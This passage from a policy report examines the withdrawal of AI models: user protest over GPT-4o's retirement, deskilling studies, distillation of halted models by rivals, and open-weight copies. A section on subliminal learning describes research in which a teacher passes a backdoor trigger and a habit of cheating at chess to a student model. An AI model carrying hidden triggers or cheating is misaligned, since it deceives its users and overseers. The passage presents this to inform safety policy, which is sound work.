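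OpenAI had a safety reason to keep GPT-4o offline, although it had not withdrawn the model as a safety measure. Wu notes that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the older model anyway. In September it took the narrower step of having ChatGPT move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, whichever one the user had picked.

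On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, effective 13 February. It explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It added that newer models now had a friendlier manner and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, that most use had shifted to GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

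Even if ChatGPT had only the 500 million weekly users it reported in April 2025, 0.1% of them would be half a million people. The percentage probably understates demand, since only paying subscribers had been able to choose the model, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for them.

Protest on X was heavier in February than in August, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The six months between the two removals had given users an unplanned transition period, in which most moved on and the company copied some of what they missed.

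### What the protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded the posts by hand. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. Some users had named their companions, which they thought could not exist on another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Lai thinks this belief explains why few people talked about taking their companion to another service. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English reactions, also quotes posts in both languages that describe the change as the loss of a friend.

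Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model made people angrier. Among 72 posts that explicitly complained about losing that choice, 31% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the other posts. Nearly all of the difference came from 31 posts with words such as "forced", so the evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern holds up, people may resist a halt less if they have some say in what happens next, such as which model takes over their conversations.

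Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, and runs to the end of March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts using categories Wu defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style and quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

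Both researchers studied people who had already joined a campaign, so their figures show what campaigners cared about, but not how many ChatGPT users were attached to the model or how long their distress lasted. Lai studied only 381 accounts, and the accounts Wu studied wrote about ten posts each.

Attachment can also work against safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o was known for pleasing people, and OpenAI rolled back one version for flattery in April 2025. A regulator trying to halt a model for being too agreeable should therefore expect the users most affected by that fault to object most strongly.

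### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best-known study of how a halt affects work covers Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and far weaker than current models. The country's data protection authority blocked it from 1 April over privacy concerns. OpenAI then disabled access for users in Italy, according to *Beyond Code* (2025), and the authority lifted the ban in late April.

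*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the public activity of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release, meaning a version of a program ready for others to install, fell by about 50% on the first two business days, then returned to normal. On a typical day about 2.4% of these users published a release, so the fall was about 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of output did not change significantly, and neither did the output of users who listed no organisation.

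Many Italians looked for ways around the ChatGPT ban. On the first working day, searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to an anonymous network, rose by roughly a tenth over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers' output fell because they spent the first two working days getting around the block.

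The same economists have since replaced that paper, and the 50% figure should not be used to predict the effect of a halt. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses data on more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and measures output more broadly. They found no systematic change in experienced developers' overall output, only a small fall on routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose.

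Their explanation is that ChatGPT was often wrong about code at the time, and beginners were the least able to notice. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Today's models are much better at coding, so a halt now would be unlikely to help beginners in this way.

Italian developers could also still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard during the halt. When Fable 5 was off in June 2026, a close substitute remained, and Hua found no significant change in developers' merged work. The Italian developers had also learned their trade without AI, which will be true of fewer developers in the future.

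### Working without the tool again

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies. They search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software was then randomly switched on or off by examination date. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists were experienced, averaging nearly 28 years in practice.

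The comparison was not randomised, because all the examinations in the first group took place before those in the second. In between, Poland suspended its screening programme, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that fatigue or a tighter schedule might explain the fall, and doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, a pattern that chance alone also tends to produce.

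The results for the AI days support these doubts. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below their unaided rate before it arrived. Such software raises detection in most trials, so something may have lowered detection on all days. The cause could be heavier workloads, different patients or weaker skills, and the study cannot separate these. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were about as common per examination after the software arrived as before.

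A Norwegian trial came closer to a real withdrawal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the percentages in the table below can be compared within each row but not between the two countries.

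| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The less experienced doctors improved with the software but lost most of that gain when they no longer had it. The trial was small, however, and its results are still compatible with a fall of about five points in the experienced group, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase.

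*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in a medical journal, describes a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years and found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Some of the researchers had helped develop the software, which is a reason for caution. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. The colonoscopy research does not establish that experienced doctors lose their skill, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

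People who are still learning may be more at risk. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), one group had AI help for 12 problems and then lost it. They solved 57% of later problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had help, and they skipped more. Some weak solvers may have used AI to pass the entry test and stayed in the AI group, which would exaggerate the gap. The researchers ran a second experiment to address this.

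*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomly offered people cheap AI help, expensive AI help or none while they practised logic puzzles. When everyone later worked alone, those without AI had improved by 1.95 correct answers per minute since the start, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. These differences are small and might be due to chance. The study showed more clearly that people's scores while using AI overstated how well they did afterwards without it. An employer who watches only output would therefore not notice a loss of skill until the model was halted.

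### Should the harm of withdrawal count?

If a regulator can estimate $H$, the harm that a halt would prevent, and $W$, the harm that withdrawing the model would do to its users, the simplest rule is to order the halt only if $H > W$. This rule has much in its favour, because the users did nothing wrong and their losses are real whatever caused them. Some of the people in Lai's study credited GPT-4o with relieving anxiety or depression. A regulator who took a model away from a thousand such people to prevent a handful of scam emails would do more harm than good.

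One objection to halting a model only when its expected harm exceeds the harm of withdrawing it is that this rewards whichever developer creates dependence fastest. Suppose two models can each help an attacker make the same weapon. Each has an expected harm of 100 units, since a single attacker is enough, and withdrawal does 10 units of harm per million dependent users. The regulator would halt a model with 5 million such users, because withdrawing it would do 50 units of harm, but not one with 20 million, because withdrawing it would do 200. A developer could protect its model by giving it away and making it hard to stop using.

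In *Ship It, Then Apologize*, an essay on the June suspension, Shah (2026) argues that the industry's incentives already favor releasing first, because companies gain from doing so and other people bear most of the burden of withdrawing a model.

The seriousness of the objection depends on how harm grows with the number of users. When each user adds about the same amount of harm, as with bad medical advice, $H$ and $W$ rise together, so rapid growth gives the developer no special protection. The rule fails for rare and catastrophic misuse, where $H$ hardly depends on the number of ordinary users.

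It also matters what $W$ includes. When the less experienced Norwegian doctors lost their software, they went back to roughly where they had started, so they lost a benefit but the tool had not made them worse. If the Polish result is right, the Polish doctors ended up finding less than they had before they ever used AI. The product caused that loss, so it would be odd to count it as a reason to keep selling the product.

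Ignoring $W$ altogether would not solve the problem. Users would bear the consequences of the developer's decisions, and complaints might force the developer to drop such a rule within a week. OpenAI reversed its decision within days, although it had a newer model to offer and no law required it to listen to users.

It is better to decide whether to halt a model separately from how to halt it. Where the danger is catastrophic, the number of dependent users should not prevent a halt, but it should determine who gets a fallback, who gets a short exemption and how much help they receive. The developer could also have to pay for that help, which would give it a reason to keep $W$ low from the start. But this may discourage developers from offering useful services to people who would come to rely on them, including lonely people with few alternatives.

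### Making withdrawal less costly

Shah asks developers to build models so that "turning it off doesn't strand the people depending on it". Giving users notice is the easiest way to start. GPT-4o's users got no notice in August 2025 and 15 days in 2026, which was enough to save conversations and try other models but hardly enough to rebuild a business process. Notice is unsuitable when the model itself is dangerous, because attackers can also use the model during the notice period. In that case, the regulator can halt the dangerous requests at once and give notice only before halting the rest.

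Tapering means withdrawing a model from some uses or users before others. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose) until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after everyone else lost it in ChatGPT. This helped organisations with work to migrate, but not the individuals who had written about losing a friend. A taper for them might have lowered the limit on conversation length each week, or let them alternate between the old model and its successor.

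OpenAI also gives workplaces temporary access to some older models if an administrator turns it on, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Requiring people to request an old model helps the developer see who still depends on it.

Users who can export their data can take their conversations, saved instructions and the model's notes about them to another service. Lai recommends archives and ways to carry parts of a relationship from one model to another. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai describes. An export does not preserve the model's behaviour, so it will not satisfy someone who thinks that only GPT-4o can be Rui. The exported text may also lead the new model to copy the old one's flattery.

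To help maintain skills, the airline could have its staff rebook some travellers by hand every month and record their time and mistakes. The Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, so if their loss of skill was real, regular practice was not enough to prevent it. Testing people without the tool would at least show how much skill they have lost while there is time to retrain them. Trainees could also learn a task unaided before they get the software.

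For critical work, an organisation can cap its use of a model until it has tested a substitute. Suppose a hospital department uses AI to read 200 urgent scans a day. If the model were halted, the department's doctors could read 120 and a second, already tested system could read 50, leaving 30 unread each day. The department should accept no more than 170 a day until it has hired another doctor or tested more backup capacity. It can send the rest to a neighbouring hospital.

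Turning away scans has drawbacks, and managers will be tempted to raise the cap when the model has worked well for a year. A regulator could make the cap a condition of using the model for urgent care, and raise it only after the hospital has operated for a full day with the model switched off.

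## Models trained on the halted model's answers

A rival developer can prepare for a model's halt by saving the model's answers and training its own model on them, a process called distillation. The new model can remain in use after the halt, so an inventory of what a halt leaves behind may need a permanent entry even for a model whose weights have never left its developer's servers.

Most distillation is ordinary engineering, in which developers train small models on the answers of their own large ones to get models that run faster and cost less. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, calls this authorised distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation*, and uses the same term for training on an open model whose licence allows it. It reserves "adversarial" for distillation by people who have only the original model's answers and often break its developer's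 terms to get them. A halt order should state whether it covers small models that the developer distilled from the halted one. If a large model gives out dangerous biology information, a small one that the same company trained on its answers may do so too, and the company can switch both off.

### From saved answers to a working student

Suppose a company wants a small model that can review rental contracts, and a large hosted model already does this well. The company gathers several thousand leases and writes questions about them, such as whether the landlord may raise the rent in the first year. It sends each question to the large model, called the teacher, and saves the answer. Lawyers, a checking program or another model filter out answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly formatted. The company then takes an existing model, called the student, and trains it further on the remaining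 questions and answers until it answers much as the teacher did.

The standard version of this last step appears in *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models. Call the questions $x_1$ to $x_N$ and the teacher's answers $y_1$ to $y_N$, and let $q_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a student with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

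$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

which makes the teacher's answers more probable. The teacher enters the formula only through the saved answers, so the company can train the student next week or next year without sending another request. After training it doesn't need the answers either. Halting the teacher prevents new questions, but the student has its own weights and runs on machines that the teacher's developer does not control.

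The training set can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described a small model they had trained partly on plans written by GPT-4o. Anyone who kept the small model can keep using it after OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o.

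Some methods need a live teacher. An agent trained only on recorded examples may make a mistake that puts it in a situation the examples didn't cover, where it makes further mistakes. To prevent this, the trainer can let the student attempt the task and ask the teacher what to do at each point the student reaches. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which concerns small agents that use websites, cites an earlier method that did this. With that method, errors grew in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. Halting the teacher would interrupt such training, though the trainer could continue with another company's model.

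### Time to collect and time to halt

The time needed to collect a training set is the number of answers divided by the number collected per day. The table below assumes an illustrative rate of 100,000 a day. The real rate depends on the number of accounts, the length of the answers and the developer's limits. The Gemini figure is Google's, as Lawfare reports it, and the last four rows come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

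| Answers collected | Number | Time at 100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| From o1, by the Shanghai researchers | About 5,000 | 72 minutes |
| From Google's Gemini, in one attack | 100,000 | 1 day |
| From Claude, by DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 days |
| From Claude, by Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 days |
| From Claude, by MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 days |
| From Claude, by all three companies | Over 16 million | 160 days |

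Anthropic took between four and five hours to cut off Fable 5's users after the June directive arrived. At the table's rate, a distiller could have collected about 19,000 answers in that time, nearly four times as many as the Shanghai project used. Over the 80 hours for which the model had been public, a distiller could have collected about 333,000. A halt is therefore likely to come too late to stop someone from collecting a small, well-chosen training set, but it can interrupt a large collection. If a developer blocked a 160-day collection after 30 days, the distiller would have less than a fifth of the answers it wanted.

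The rate could also be much higher. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind the 16 million exchanges. If each had sent 100 requests a day, they would have finished in a week.

Advance notice of a halt gives customers time to prepare, but it also gives distillers time to collect more answers. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and a distiller collecting 100,000 answers a day could collect 6 million in that time. This matters little for an ordinary retirement, but it is another reason not to announce a safety halt long before carrying it out.

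### What Anthropic and three US agencies reported

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had concentrated on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers, Moonshot on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that use tools, and MiniMax on coding agents. Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies through technical records of the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own services.

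Anthropic found MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller that can switch models in a day loses little when one goes offline, as long as a comparable model remains available. Developers also cannot count on a delay between releasing a model and distillers collecting its answers.

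On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated and widened the accusation in advisory AA26-251A, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory itself (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had made millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data.

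The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development in AI.

At least one part of the advisory needs correcting or explaining. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek published R1. The agencies may have been counting later updates of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give.

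Anthropic has commercial reasons to complain about cheaper rivals, and it supports the export controls that its findings help to justify. Its records are still the best evidence, since only the teacher's developer can see who asked what. They show how many answers the teacher gave, but not how much those answers improved the students. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

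### Kimi K3

The most disputed case is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion *parameters*, the numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot opened hosted access on 16 July 2026, acknowledging in the launch post on Kimi's site that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall. It released the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

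On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5 on a large scale. According to Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, he presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had been used to train K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The September advisory stated that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

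*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had already denied rumours on 21 July that K3 was a distilled small model, crediting its performance to original architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that after Kratsios's accusation, Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked on X that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, counting from Fable 5's release on 1 July. The article also quotes researchers who called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

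China's commerce ministry made the same argument about timing. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, its spokesperson said the accusation ignored the short interval between the releases and lacked any real evidence. The spokesperson added that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

Xian's 15 days leave out Fable 5's short first release in June. Including that release, people could use Fable 5 for about 18 days before K3's launch. Nobody could build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch in that time, so K3 can't simply be a copy of Fable 5. But Moonshot could still have used some of Fable 5's answers in the last weeks of training. Developers train a model first on an enormous body of text and then on much smaller sets of examples, and distilled answers usually go into the second stage. At 100,000 a day,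 18 days would yield 1.8 million answers.

An original architecture would not rule out training on Claude's answers either, because a developer can train a new architecture on any model's answers. *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes the Michigan State University physicist Stephen Hsu, who called K3 an original architecture built from scratch and not a compressed imitation. Moonshot says the design makes K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. Huang denied that K3 was a copy of an existing model, but that does not rule out some use of Claude's answers.

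Even Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI and strongly criticised K3's release, accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance, according to 李. Anthropic's request logs and Moonshot's records of its training data would help to show how much distillation contributed. On the public evidence, it is plausible that Moonshot used some of Fable 5's answers, but nobody has shown that they made much difference.

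If Moonshot did train K3 on the halted model's answers, the June suspension left it less time to collect them but could not take back any it already had. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so nobody can recall K3 either.

### How much of the teacher's ability passes over

In an April memo, Kratsios said that foreign distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models but could sell similar models at a lower price, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Reuters likewise describes distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in smaller systems.

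*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes a suitable way to measure what a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. The researchers train students on 4,000 teacher answers, then put new questions to the teacher, the trained student and the same student without the training. The difference between the two students shows what the answers added. Outsiders cannot run this comparison on K3 because Moonshot has not published a version trained without the disputed data, if any was used.

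Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested K3's hacking skills and found them significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Those were the skills that had led the US government to order the June halt. This result would be expected if Moonshot made little use of Fable 5, but also if it collected many answers and Fable 5's classifiers blocked the dangerous ones. A distiller can train only on the answers the teacher model gives, so safeguards that hold up also limit what a student model can learn.

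A student model tends not to inherit its teacher's safeguards. Someone who wants a coding model asks coding questions and throws away refusals, so the student sees few examples of the teacher refusing. Anthropic thinks such students are unlikely to keep its protections, and the Frontier Model Forum expects them to learn little, if any, of the teacher's safety training. The student may still refuse some requests because of its earlier training. But a regulator who halts a model because people can get past its filters should expect its students to be weaker and possibly easier to misuse.

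### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering the training data doesn't always keep a teacher model's faults out of its student. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes to a student through data unrelated to that trait. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers tended to name owls as its favourite animal.

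Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond Owls* whether more complicated traits could pass in the same way. They trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, collected 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions, and removed anything about counting or spelling. They also trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random settings, and steered another towards cheating in a chess game that it could not win honestly.

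| Trait | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Predicting the random network (share of variation explained) | Almost no usable answers | 38% | 92% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | 10.9% of games | 58.3% | 100% |

A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions did not improve at counting, so the gain came from the teacher. The researchers also passed on a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student, trained on number sequences, answered 23.5% of such prompts in French and none with men's names.

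The effect is fragile. In Cloud and colleagues' work, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, because the teacher and student must be built from the same base model. For the random network, Dubiński and colleagues got a useful result only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next words or word fragments. A student trained on the text alone learned the right format but not the right numbers.

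Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found further limits. LoRA reduces the compute needed to train a model by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to its fixed weights, and its *rank* sets how many numbers are added. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect faded at much higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect did not appear in Llama 3.1. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt it had trained with, but only 12.9% without it, close to its original 8.9%.

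Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely when a rival trains its own base model on Claude's text without access to the probabilities. The rival's model can still pick up faults that are visible in the answers, such as flattery, by ordinary imitation. Subliminal learning is much more likely inside the teacher's own company, which can start a small model from the same base and has all the probabilities. If a developer halts a model because of a backdoor or a habit of cheating, it should test every student it made from that model, even those trained on apparently harmless data.

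### Countermeasures and what they cost honest users

*Detection* means looking for the request patterns that distillation produces, such as thousands of variations on one task from accounts that act together. Anthropic has built classifiers for this. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that people also use every method on its list for harmless reasons. An airline that sends its new fallback model thousands of past conversations, as a careful integrator should, may look much like a distiller.

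As with classifiers that block dangerous requests, most of what a detector flags may be harmless. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts and 24,000 of them belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts would flag about 21,600 distillers and 100,000 honest users. Cutting off every flagged account would be unfair to the honest users, so the developer needs people to review the flagged accounts and a quick way for users to appeal.

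The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. In the invented example, this would happen to five customers for every distiller. The harm could be serious if the altered answer concerns a drug dose or a safety calculation. Openly refusing to answer is safer for anyone who may be innocent, but it tells a real distiller that the developer has noticed.

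*Identity checks* make it harder to open many accounts. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the routes people most often exploited for fraudulent accounts. The extra paperwork will make some students, researchers and small companies give up, but a developer that knows its customers can more easily warn them after a halt. Identity checks do not stop a verified customer from saving answers. The agencies also want companies to share information about suspicious accounts, which exposes customers' activity to their suppliers' competitors.

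Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and the companies that run them typically hide the full text. This keeps some of the best training material from people who would train other models on it, but it also makes it harder for honest users, such as engineers and auditors, to find the step where an answer went wrong. The protection is only partial, since the Shanghai researchers made a training set from o1's answers even though OpenAI hid its full reasoning from users.

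Investigators can trace a student model to its teacher by its outputs, but only after the student has been trained. The student has its own weights, so a mark hidden in the teacher's weights would not appear in them. Investigators instead choose questions on which unrelated models rarely agree and compare the suspect's answers with the teacher's. Suppose unrelated models match the teacher on about two of 200 such questions (1%). A suspect that matches on 20 was almost certainly trained on the teacher's answers or on text derived from them.

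People post AI answers all over the internet, so a developer may train on them without ever querying the teacher model, which weakens the accusation. A match also doesn't show how much the student gained from the teacher's answers. The teacher's developer could strengthen the test by planting unusual wording in its answers, but all its customers would have to read it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told Bloomberg in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT in this way.

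Proof of origin is most useful before the student model's weights are published, while its developer can still withdraw it. Kratsios made his accusation five days before Moonshot published K3's weights.

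## Models whose weights have been published

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still delete the download page, shut down the versions it hosts, stop issuing updates and stop giving new users permission to run the model. It cannot delete other people's copies or the models they have derived from them.

### What the developer can still withdraw

Deleting the download page makes a model harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that ending downloads can slow a model's spread, and suggests publishing a safer replacement so that people abandon the old version sooner. People who only want a working model may well switch, but those who chose the old one for a dangerous capability have no reason to.

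Shutting down the hosted versions of an open-weight model cuts off only the people who can't run it themselves, while shutting down a closed model cuts off everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. The company rolled back its over-flattering GPT-4o update within days, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

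Updates help only the people who install them, as with other open software. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, describes his project's approach in the essay *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es). Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. This works because site owners want their sites to be secure, whereas a person misusing a model wants to keep the flaw.

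Permission is the weakest of the four. Some common licences, such as Apache 2.0, grant it irrevocably to anyone who keeps to their terms, so the developer can only refuse to license later versions. Other licences forbid particular uses, but the developer has to find violators and sue them. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited this. Withdrawing permission works on law-abiding companies with legal departments, but regulators are probably more worried about other users.

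### Counting copies and derivatives

Most people get open-weight models from Hugging Face, which grew to 13 million users in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). It now hosts more than 3 million public models, according to the company's autumn survey, reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). In its summer survey, reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

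Alibaba's Qwen is the most popular family. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading language models from all developers. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of Qwen derivatives in August, and Alibaba gave Fortune (2026) much higher figures.

| Count | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of the leading language models since late 2023 | 2.04 billion | March 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
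| Downloads of Qwen models in that total | 942 million | March 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads of Qwen models in six months | Over 3 billion | August 2026 | Alibaba, in Fortune |
| Models derived from Qwen | 151,448 | August 2026 | Hugging Face, in Constellation Research |
| Models derived from Qwen | Over 300,000 | August 2026 | Alibaba, in Fortune |
| Models derived from Qwen | Over 170,000 | December 2026 | Hugging Face, in 凤凰网 |

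A model's download count differs from the number of copies that exist. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so a program that downloads the same model each night for software testing adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand servers adds one. Copies that people get from other sites or from each other add none. Counts of derivatives are also incomplete, because Hugging Face relies on uploaders to name the parent model, and private derivatives never appear. Alibaba may be counting models on other sites, which would help explain why its total is twice Hugging Face's for the same month.

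Hugging Face recorded 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, if a regulator took a week to decide whether to act against Qwen, people would upload another 1,260 to 1,470.

Many of these models are modified versions of earlier ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) sorted Hugging Face downloads by how each model was made. Fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models with further general training for 16%, and compressed versions for 4%. Another 7% were of models that had been modified two or more times. A person who downloads one of those may never have heard of the original model, and an order that names only the original would not cover the downloaded one.

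Copies also spread quickly. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, listed 410,100 downloads of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 about a week after its release on 4 September 2026. At that average rate, an open-weight model would have been downloaded about 195,000 times in 80 hours, the length of time Claude Fable 5 was public before its suspension.

### LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan as a *torrent*. Users download a torrent by fetching pieces of the files from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down.

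Meta sent a copyright notice that got a download tool removed from GitHub, but the torrent kept working. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. Stanford researchers, who had obtained the weights legitimately from Meta, trained that version into a chatbot called Alpaca and put a demonstration online. They soon took the demonstration down because of its cost and its false answers, but left the training data and code public, so anyone with the leaked weights could rebuild Alpaca. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

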